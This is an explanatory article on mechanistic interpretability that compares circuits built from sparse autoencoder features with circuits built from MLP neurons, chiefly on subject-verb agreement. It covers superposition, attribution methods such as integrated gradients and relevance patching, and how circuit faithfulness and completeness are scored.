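# Whether sparse autoencoder features are better circuit units than neurons or attention heads

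## Circuits, their units and how they are scored

A circuit is a part of a neural network, usually a small one, that accounts for one of the network's behaviours, such as producing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training produces the algorithms inside a language model without comments or labels, and researchers try to recover an algorithm by identifying its circuit.

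A circuit is made of units, the smallest parts it can include or leave out. Attention heads and neurons are the obvious candidates because they are part of the network's architecture. Many researchers now prefer features, which are directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns from the activity inside the first. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argued that heads and neurons are too hard to interpret, and built their circuits from features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replied in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give equally sparse circuits if one picks the right neurons and a good method for ranking them. Whether features are the better unit depends both on what "better" means and on measurements of circuits.

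### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next as a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output back in. If $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of that layer's two halves, then

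$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

The first half, the attention layer, moves information between token positions. It has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each adds a vector to the residual stream. At position $i$ a head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much each token contributes, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from it. One head might carry the fact that a subject is plural from the noun to the position where the model predicts the verb.

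The second half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. It uses a matrix to expand the residual-stream vector into a list typically four times as long, then applies a nonlinear function to the entries. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix, the output projection, then shrinks the list back to the width of the residual stream.

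After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model assigns it. Circuit researchers usually measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For "The parents", that would be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

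### Heads, neurons and output coordinates

Attention heads were the first units used for circuits in language models of realistic size. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how the small language model GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the menu to" with "Ann". They found a circuit of 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes by function. A reader can keep track of 26 parts, but each head is a large unit. Its output commonly spans 64 or 128 dimensions, so it could do several unrelated jobs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) pointed to evidence that heads do respond to unrelated things.

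Neurons are much finer units. A neuron here is one hidden value inside an MLP layer, taken after the nonlinearity and before the output projection. An output coordinate, by contrast, is one entry of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Both are single numbers at a fixed place in the model, and the literature sometimes calls both neurons, which has caused problems.

Neurons differ from residual stream coordinates because of the nonlinearity. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to undo the rotation, the model behaves exactly as before, so nothing made the old coordinates special. Rotating neurons, however, can change the computation. For example, a ReLU turns the hidden values 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU and rotate it back afterward, the result is 1 and −1. In *Toy Models of Superposition*,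 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" more loosely, for any coordinate direction "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity", as they say in a footnote. Arora and colleagues object that earlier comparisons therefore set features against output coordinates, which there is no particular reason to expect to be meaningful. When a paper reports that features outperform neurons, the first thing to check is where in the MLP layer the neurons came from.

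### Features and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations at one place in a language model. It has an encoder and a decoder. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),$$

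and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them,

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction of length one in the model's activation space. That direction, together with its activation $f_i(x)$, is a feature, and the full set of directions is a dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|\Big].$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero on each token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active per token. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

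A dictionary can have many more features than the activation it decomposes has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, and Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as activation dimensions. The training loss measures only how well the features reconstruct the activation and how sparse they are. It doesn't include the language model's output or whether a person could understand a feature, so researchers have to test afterwards for any other property they want features to have.

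The reconstruction is also never perfect. Marks and colleagues therefore write an activation as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x),$$

where the error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. This holds exactly, by definition, so a researcher can treat features and error terms as parts of the model without changing its output. In their dictionaries the error held between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. They let error terms into their circuits as units of their own, which is honest bookkeeping, but an error term is an entire vector with no label. Sharkey and colleagues call this an inadequate solution, since the error contains everything that the features miss. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out, a circuit can preserve the model's output while leaning on computation in exactly these unexplained remainders.

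### The superposition argument

The usual argument for using sparse autoencoder features instead of a model's existing neurons starts with the fact that a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

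The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. If each feature is rarely active, overlapping features are rarely active together, and a nonlinearity can filter out most of the remaining noise.

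Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers both exactly unless both are active. If each is active independently on 1 percent of inputs, this readout recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance. A linear readout can recover at most 50 percent, however sparse the features are. The packing therefore needs the nonlinearity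 as well as sparsity to be usable.

An invented example shows what superposition would do to a circuit. Suppose a plural subject raises neurons 1, 2 and 3 by one unit each, French text raises neurons 2, 4 and 5, and a closing quotation mark raises neurons 2, 6 and 7. Each concept is spread over three neurons, and neuron 2 responds to all three concepts. A later part of the model adds up neurons 1, 2 and 3 and promotes "are" only when the sum exceeds 2.5. A plural subject gives 3. French text gives 1, and French text with a closing quotation mark gives 2, so neither promotes "are". Nine neurons can represent twelve concepts this way, with no two concepts sharing more than one neuron. "Are" can be promoted without a plural subject only when at least three other concepts are active at once.

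A circuit for verb agreement in this model needs one unit at this layer if the units are features, but three if they are neurons. If any of the three neurons is left out, the sum reaches only 2 and the plural verb gets no support. Neurons are also harder to label. The inputs that most activate neuron 2 include plural subjects, French and quotation marks, so no short description of it is accurate. Switching off neuron 2 to remove the model's representation of grammatical number would also damage its handling of French and quotation marks.

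That case for features has gaps, since polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features at right angles are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model's loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition, which makes polysemanticity hard to train away.

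The argument also depends on the dictionary finding the model's own concepts. Dictionaries have several known faults, including feature splitting and absorption. If a dictionary splits the plural concept into a dozen narrower features, the feature circuit can end up larger than the neuron circuit. Some researchers also now dispute that neurons are as mixed as the superposition account implies.

### How researchers find a circuit

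Whatever the unit, the search runs in much the same way. It starts from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric $m$, here the score for "are" minus the score for "is". To measure how much a unit $a$ matters, a researcher runs the model on the first input but overwrites that unit with the value it takes on the second. This is activation patching, and the resulting change is the unit's indirect effect:

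$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\mathrm{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

Patching a unit that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural will change the metric a lot, while patching most other units will hardly change it. But exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every unit, which is practical for a few hundred heads but not for hundreds of thousands of features.

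Attribution replaces the experiment with an estimate from gradients. The cheapest version, attribution patching, multiplies the slope of the metric with respect to the unit by the change in the unit:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a_{\mathrm{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\mathrm{patch}} - a_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit at once, but it is inaccurate where the metric is curved. Suppose the metric rises from 0 to 1 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and patching lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the unit is left out of the circuit.

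Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. With ten points, spaced as Marks and colleagues space them, the estimate in this example is −1.2, and more points bring it closer to −1. They found the single-slope estimate accurate for most features and error terms but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients. The choice of estimator matters because a poor one can make a good unit look bad.

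After scoring the units, the researcher keeps those above a threshold or the top $k$. Many methods also score and prune the connections between units in the same way. Researchers count units differently. Arora and colleagues, for example, count the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

### Scoring a circuit

To test the result, the researcher disables everything outside the circuit. The usual way is mean ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. For a circuit with the set of units $V$ inside a model $M$,

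$$C(x) = M\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = \bar{v})\ \text{for every}\ v \notin V\big), \qquad \bar{v} = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}}[v(d)].$$

Replacing a unit's activation with its average over the task's inputs keeps what those inputs have in common and removes what is specific to the current input. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

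Wang and colleagues judged their 26 heads by faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and later work kept the first two in a normalised form. Write $m(C)$ for the average metric with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(\emptyset)$ for the model with every unit ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for the model with only the circuit ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

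A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score is better. A low score means that little of the behaviour survives once the circuit is removed.

Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model and 0.4 with everything ablated. The circuit alone gives 3.1, so its faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75. The model without the circuit gives 0.76, so completeness is (0.76 − 0.4) / 3.6 = 0.10. If contributions were additive, the model without the circuit would score 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The missing 0.15 comes from units outside the circuit that work only in combination with it.

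Faithfulness on its own is a weak test because a model can hold two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one copy then scores a perfect 1 for faithfulness but also 1 for completeness, where 1 is the worst score. Patching one copy at a time would show no effect for either.

Neither score has to lie between 0 and 1. A circuit that leaves out units working against the right answer can do better than the full model; in the example above, a logit difference of 4.4 would give 1.11. A circuit can also do worse than no circuit at all, which gives a negative score. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Another circuit, found on sentences with filler text,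 scored 0.18 on those sentences and 0.33 on the plain two-person ones. These circuits kept only 5 percent of the model's connections, which is a severe test. A faithfulness score means little without the inputs it was measured on and the size of the circuit.

### Three meanings of "better"

Researchers who call one unit better than another may mean that circuits built from it are smaller at equal faithfulness, more faithful at equal size, or easier for people to understand.

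The first two claims both come from the same plot of faithfulness against size. They agree if one curve lies above the other everywhere, but they can conflict if the curves cross. Suppose features reach a faithfulness of 0.6 with 50 units and then level off at 0.8, because the researcher has left out the error terms, which account for the rest. Neurons need 400 units to reach 0.6 but get to 0.95 with 2,000. Which unit looks better then depends on how much faithfulness the researcher needs, since features take one-eighth as many units to reach 0.6 but never reach 0.9.

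Circuit size is hard to compare across types of unit. Twenty-six heads are not obviously a smaller explanation than 200 neurons, because one head can hold so much. An error term may count as one unit even when it is as wide as the whole activation, and Marks and colleagues concede that error terms "cannot be fairly compared to neurons". The count also leaves out the dictionary itself, with its thousands of learned directions.

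A circuit small enough to understand can leave out most of the behaviour. To study how a small model makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 units remained, few enough to annotate by hand. The annotated circuit gives a clear account of how the model detects the subject's number and carries it past the clause. But its faithfulness is 0.21, so by that measure it misses roughly four fifths of the behaviour. A lower threshold would have raised faithfulness but left too many units to annotate by hand.

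A sparse circuit can still be unreadable. Sharkey and colleagues point to the limiting case of a dictionary so large that it assigns one feature to each data point, which would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues ask for a label that describes the inputs that activate a feature, but also that the feature's effects on later layers should make sense and fit that label.

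Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction between replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction without changing the model's behaviour and having an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions not used to build it. A high faithfulness score on held-out sentences of the same type falls short of the second. A circuit could score highly even if all its units were mislabelled, because ablation does not use the labels.

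## Features against neurons on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues made the first direct comparison of feature circuits with neuron circuits, using subject-verb agreement as the task. Changing one word flips the correct answer, and templates can generate as many sentence pairs as needed. The researchers used the four sentence types below. In the last two, the noun nearest the verb is not its subject, so a model that agreed with the nearest noun would often get the verb wrong.

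| Sentence type | Input | Altered input | Right and wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are, is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like, likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have, has |

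### The first comparison

Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. They trained one sparse autoencoder for the embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They scored features and error terms with integrated gradients, then gradually lowered the threshold for inclusion to measure how faithfulness changed with circuit size. They repeated the procedure with what they called neurons, the individual coordinates of the model's activation vectors. Those circuits had no error terms because a vector's coordinates reconstruct it exactly.

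Feature circuits explained most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. The published version of the paper added a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, for which Google had released the Gemma Scope autoencoders. For this model, Marks and colleagues put the figures at about 500 feature nodes and about 50,000 neurons.

Both sets of numbers leave out the first third of the model, because Marks and colleagues began scoring at layer 2. Units in the earlier layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuits. A feature that detects "parents", for example, does not help with "secretaries". Starting at layer 2 is a reasonable way to test the rest of the circuit on new sentences, but the counts exclude whatever turns a particular noun into a general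 signal for "plural".

The completeness results also favoured features. Ablating only a few feature nodes left the model unable to pick the right verb, even with every error term left in place. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and, as Marks and colleagues later found, thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

They also argued for features on other grounds, including human ratings of interpretability and an experiment in which they edited a classifier. The agreement circuits were supposed to be readable as well, and to check this they annotated two small ones for agreement across a relative clause, the 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M and a 223-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B. They describe two pathways in both models. In one, features that detect the subject's number directly promote matching verb forms. The other starts from the same detectors but carries the number to the end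 of the clause, using features that mark where a clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase's head noun and stay active until the phrase ends.

There was some evidence that these features apply to different grammatical constructions. In Pythia-70M, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared over 85 percent of their features. But the Gemma-2-2B circuit, like the one in Pythia-70M, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and the main comparison with neurons used larger circuits.

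### What counts as one node

The feature circuits got a good part of their faithfulness from error terms, the parts of the activations that the features failed to reconstruct. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error terms, performance fell sharply, which lowered the best faithfulness a circuit could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP error terms did less damage.

Each error term is a vector but counted as one node. In Pythia-70M an error term has 512 entries, so three error terms contain more numbers than the 1,500-neuron circuit. In Gemma-2-2B an error term has 2,304 entries, so 22 of them contain more numbers than 50,000 neurons do. Counting every entry as a node would overcorrect, though, because the model's choice of verb may depend on a single direction within the error.

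The completeness result is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Removing a few features destroyed the behaviour even though the error terms stayed in the model, so the error terms could not make up for the missing features.

Both results have another problem. The "neurons" were output coordinates or residual stream coordinates, which do not form a privileged basis. If the model represents "plural" as a direction in a 512-dimensional space, unrelated to the axes, one feature can capture that direction, but it takes roughly the 64 largest coordinates to account for half of its squared length. A circuit of output coordinates would therefore be dozens of times too large even if the model had one hidden neuron for each concept.

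The comparison therefore established that features are a much better unit than output coordinates. It said little about neurons in the usual sense.

### The same test with true neurons

Arora and colleagues reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M, using code built on the original. For each sentence type, they used 300 pairs to find circuits and 40 others to test them. As circuit units, they tried true MLP neurons and the coordinates of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. For features, they used Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, in the version with eight times as many features as activation dimensions. As before, the feature circuits could include error terms as single nodes.

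The ranking method was at first the same as well. For a unit $v$ with value $v(x)$ on the original input and $v(x')$ on the altered one, integrated gradients gives the score

$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m\big(M, x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = v^{(i)})\big)}{\partial v}, \qquad v^{(i)} = v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$, $m$ is the logit difference and $n$ is ten.

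At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than the feature circuits. Most of the features' apparent advantage therefore disappeared when the measurement moved from the MLP layer's output to its hidden values, one matrix multiplication earlier.

Arora and colleagues also found that neurons had a wider spread of scores than the other coordinates, with more extreme outliers. A small circuit needs this kind of distribution because researchers build it by taking the highest scores first. The top neurons came from all depths of the model, while the top MLP output coordinates came almost entirely from the last two layers, so a small circuit built from those coordinates would leave out most of the earlier computation.

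Both teams tested Gemma-2-2B, so their results allow a rough check on how much of the original gap came from the baseline. In that model, Marks and colleagues needed about 100 times as many output coordinates as feature nodes, and Arora and colleagues found that true neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP output coordinates did. The two ratios are not exactly comparable, because Marks and colleagues' circuits combined units from attention, MLP layers and the residual stream. But they are close enough to suggest that the choice of coordinates accounts for most of the gap in that model.

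The rerun's circuits look smaller than they are because it ablates only the kind of unit under test. When that unit is the MLP neuron, the attention layers keep running but aren't counted, even though only attention can move the subject's grammatical number from the noun to the position where the model predicts the verb. A circuit of MLP neurons therefore includes only the MLP part of the mechanism and leaves out the attention heads it depends on. The same is true of a circuit of MLP output features, so neurons and MLP features can be compared fairly. Residual stream features don't have this advantage, because everything the attention layers write passes through the residual stream.

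### How RelP scores a neuron

To close the remaining gap, Arora and colleagues changed how they ranked the units. They objected that integrated gradients takes a lot of compute, since every step requires a backward pass, and that it is imprecise in deep models, where a few steps can approximate a long, crooked path badly. The original method also guaranteed that the scores of all the inputs add up to the output, but researchers have since adapted it to units inside the network in several ways, and these versions need not keep that guarantee.

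The replacement was relevance patching (RelP), which computes gradients through a substitute model that gives exactly the same outputs as the original but has simpler derivatives. The substitute computes certain quantities as usual in the forward pass, then treats them as constants in the backward pass. Llama 3.1 has three kinds of operation that need this treatment.

The first is normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream vector by its typical size, $\sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$, before each layer. RelP freezes that divisor, so normalisation becomes multiplication by a fixed number.

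In attention, RelP freezes the weights $A_{ij}$ with which a head copies from each position, so the head's output becomes a fixed weighted sum. RelP therefore measures a unit's effect on what the head copies, but not on how much it copies from each position.

The MLP layer takes more work. In Llama it is a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of its input together:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u \cdot \sigma(u).$$

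Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $h$ is a neuron. RelP freezes $\sigma(u)$.

This helps, for example, at SiLU's minimum, near $u = -1.28$, where its value is about −0.28. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give the input no credit, even though setting the input to zero would change the output by 0.28. The frozen factor is $\sigma(-1.28) \approx 0.22$, so the input gets the correct credit of $-1.28 \times 0.22 \approx -0.28$.

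After all this freezing, the one operation that is still not linear is the product of the two projections, and it counts everything twice. Take a neuron whose two factors are 2 and 3, so that its value is 6. The slope with respect to the first factor is 3, which gives that factor a credit of $3 \times 2 = 6$. The second factor gets $2 \times 3 = 6$ as well, and the total is 12. In general, with $s$ for the frozen values of $\sigma$,

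$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,x = 2\, s \odot (W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x) = 2h(x).$$

The half rule corrects this by dividing the gradient by two at every such product. Without it, the error would compound and overstate the attribution to a path through ten MLP layers by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Units early in the model would then look far more important than they are.

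With the half rule in place, the total score stays the same from one layer to the next. Arora and colleagues call this property completeness, which has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit. The score itself is then simple:

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m(M_{\mathrm{replacement}}, x)}{\partial v}.$$

One backward pass gives this for every neuron at once, against ten for integrated gradients in their setup.

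The proof that RelP conserves credit covers only comparisons with zero, but on paired data each sentence is compared with the other sentence in its pair. If both factors of a neuron fall from 3 to 1, their product falls by 8, but the half rule accounts for only 6. RelP is therefore an approximation on paired data and has to be judged by its results. A poor approximation cannot inflate those results, because Arora and colleagues use RelP only to rank units and then test the finished circuit on the original model.

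On that test, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 458,752 MLP neurons at every token position. RelP also improved the circuits of output coordinates and residual-stream coordinates, but it helped features of the MLP output only slightly and features of the residual stream not at all. Since RelP helped neurons more than features, part of the gap that remained under integrated gradients must have come from ranking neurons badly, and had little to do with how the model spreads its computation over them.

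RelP may not be a better method in general. Arora and colleagues also ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores how well a method finds circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In their table, RelP ties with edge attribution patching, an older method that relies on a single ordinary gradient, at an average error of 0.08 over five tasks, although they called RelP the best performer. The evidence that RelP matters for neurons comes from the agreement task.

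### Reading the neuron circuit

Arora and colleagues inspected a 500-node neuron circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, using neuron descriptions written by a language model. Its layout resembles that of the feature circuits in Pythia-70M. The important neurons at the subject and the following preposition are mostly in the middle layers and encode the noun's number. Those at the last word before the verb are in the final layers and encode the verb's form. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 activates before forms of "be".

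Other neurons are harder to interpret. One in layer 30 has high values at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and strongly negative values on plural verbs and nouns in German and Ukrainian. A generous reader could find plurality in both. The automatic descriptions of some other top neurons mention chemical production or the word "Times".

The 500 nodes also include some neurons more than once. For example, a layer 19 neuron that responds to plural subjects is listed at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. Even so, Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. They made more progress interpreting a smaller circuit for recalling state capitals, but on agreement neither features nor neurons have yet given a circuit that is both faithful and short enough to read through.

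### Unpaired data, edges and other models

For most behaviours, nobody knows in advance which altered input to compare with the original, so Arora and colleagues repeated the search using only the original sentences, comparing each unit's value with zero. Neurons did better here than on sentence pairs. Even with integrated gradients, neuron circuits were considerably smaller than those built from features or the other alternatives, and RelP made them smaller still. The ordering held when the researchers ablated units to zero instead of to their mean.

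This result could matter more than the paired one because it is closer to how people would want to use circuits. But the search still involved some contrast. The metric was the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, so the researchers had to know which two words to compare. The sentences also came from the same four templates.

A circuit also has connections, and Arora and colleagues tested how well RelP finds those. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and gave each edge a weight equal to the part of the target neuron's score that comes from the source neuron:

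$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathrm{RelP}_{s \to t}}{v_t}\,\mathrm{RelP}_t.$$

If the target's activation is 2, the source contributes 0.5 of that 2, and the target's score is 0.8, the flow along the edge is 0.2. The best version counted only direct effects, leaving out paths through neurons in the layers between. It reached over 80 percent faithfulness with about $10^5$ edges and did better than integrated gradients at every size.

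The paper's edge counts are inconsistent. Arora and colleagues say that $10^5$ edges are 10 percent of the candidates, but they also say that there are at most $5 \cdot 10^5$ candidates, which would make it 20 percent. The total of $5 \cdot 10^5$ looks right, because a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs and influence runs in only one direction within a pair. Counting every pair twice would give about a million candidates, and $10^5$ is 10 percent of that. The circuit therefore had either about 50,000 edges or about 20 percent of the candidates.

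In both cases the circuit keeps 50 to 100 edges for every neuron in the starting set, too many for anyone to follow in a diagram. The experiment also compared ways of scoring edges between neurons and included no feature circuits, so it is not evidence that neurons are more sparsely connected than features.

Finally, Arora and colleagues extended the comparison to two Gemma 2 models. In the 2B model, they compared neurons with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and in the 9B model with one of about 16,000. Neurons came close to the features in each case, and the wider dictionary did not give noticeably smaller circuits. These tests are useful because they cover a second family of autoencoders, trained by a different team. But Arora and colleagues describe the results more cautiously than those for Llama, saying that neurons "approach" the features or "remain competitive"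 with them, which suggests that the features kept a small lead.

### How far parity extends

The rerun supports the claim that, on subject-verb agreement, neurons give circuits about as small and as faithful as features from public autoencoders do. Arora and colleagues similarly call neurons "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs" in their abstract. They also argue that neurons are more faithful in principle, because a full set of neurons reproduces the model exactly, while a full set of features leaves an error. That is true when all units are included, but it does not show that a smaller neuron circuit is more faithful than a feature circuit of the same size.

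Counting each error term as one node favors the feature circuits, because an error term in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, but neurons still matched the features. However, the comparison used general-purpose autoencoders released by other teams, including Llama Scope, and a better dictionary might give smaller circuits. The result therefore doesn't show that neurons would match the best features that could be learned.

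The task is also narrow. The subject is always in the same place in the templates, so a unit that matters for one sentence tends to matter at the same position in the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested circuits on six other tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions. It examined how much the circuits for different examples of a task overlap, how much accuracy falls when the shared part is removed, and whether removing that part lowers accuracy on the task more than removing another task's circuit does.

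The tests on Gemma-2-2B covered both features and neurons, and the results were very similar. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 28.3 percent of the original accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. Features and neurons did equally well on every task in the test of whether the circuit was needed at all. Features were slightly more consistent from example to example on five of the six tasks.

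Neither features nor neurons were consistent in absolute terms. Across the five models in the study, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4 percent of any one example's circuit. Li and Subramani conclude that neurons are too fine a unit to characterise a task. Their settings may explain part of the low recurrence. They kept the top 10 percent of units for each example, which is more than 20,000 neurons, although 200 were enough for subject-verb agreement. Most of such a circuit could be noise, which would not recur across examples. The comparison of features with neurons is safer because the study applied the same rule to both, but it covers only consistency and specificity, so it does not show which unit gives the smaller faithful circuit.

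They also found that removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged, and that RelP and a version of integrated gradients pick quite different neurons. The first result fits with the circuit of attention heads that Wang and colleagues found for the task in GPT-2 small. A method restricted to MLP neurons can miss such a mechanism altogether. As for the second result, only 16 percent of the neurons that either method chose for the same task were chosen by both. If two reasonable methods can disagree that much, the neuron circuit found for a behaviour depends partly on the method, and a comparison between units has to try more than one.

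In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search on ordinary text. They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, grouped those that repeatedly mattered on the same prompts, and tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction mostly intact.

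Researchers who were not looking for agreement found two groups of nine neurons that affect it. One group, spread over nine layers, selects "is" or "are" after "there". Given "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model predicts "are" with a probability close to 1, but removing the group changes the top prediction to "is". The other group detects the plural ending "-s", and removing it makes the model continue as if the noun were singular. These groups are far smaller than the 200-node circuits, but they explain less, because the tests cover only the layers that a group occupies and only the last token of the prompt. The attention layers and all the earlier positions remain intact.

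The search also turned up a real case of the redundancy that can give a circuit high faithfulness but poor completeness. Shilov and colleagues analyzed a group of six neurons that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them changed almost nothing, even though one neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the effect when it is the only one left.

Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 percent of new prompts. In a smaller run, the real groups did so on 9.9 percent of prompts, and groups with shuffled members on 2.9 percent. Shilov and colleagues caution that their method may have missed many groups, so 10.3 percent is not an upper limit. The search did not include features, so it provides no feature coverage to compare with these figures.

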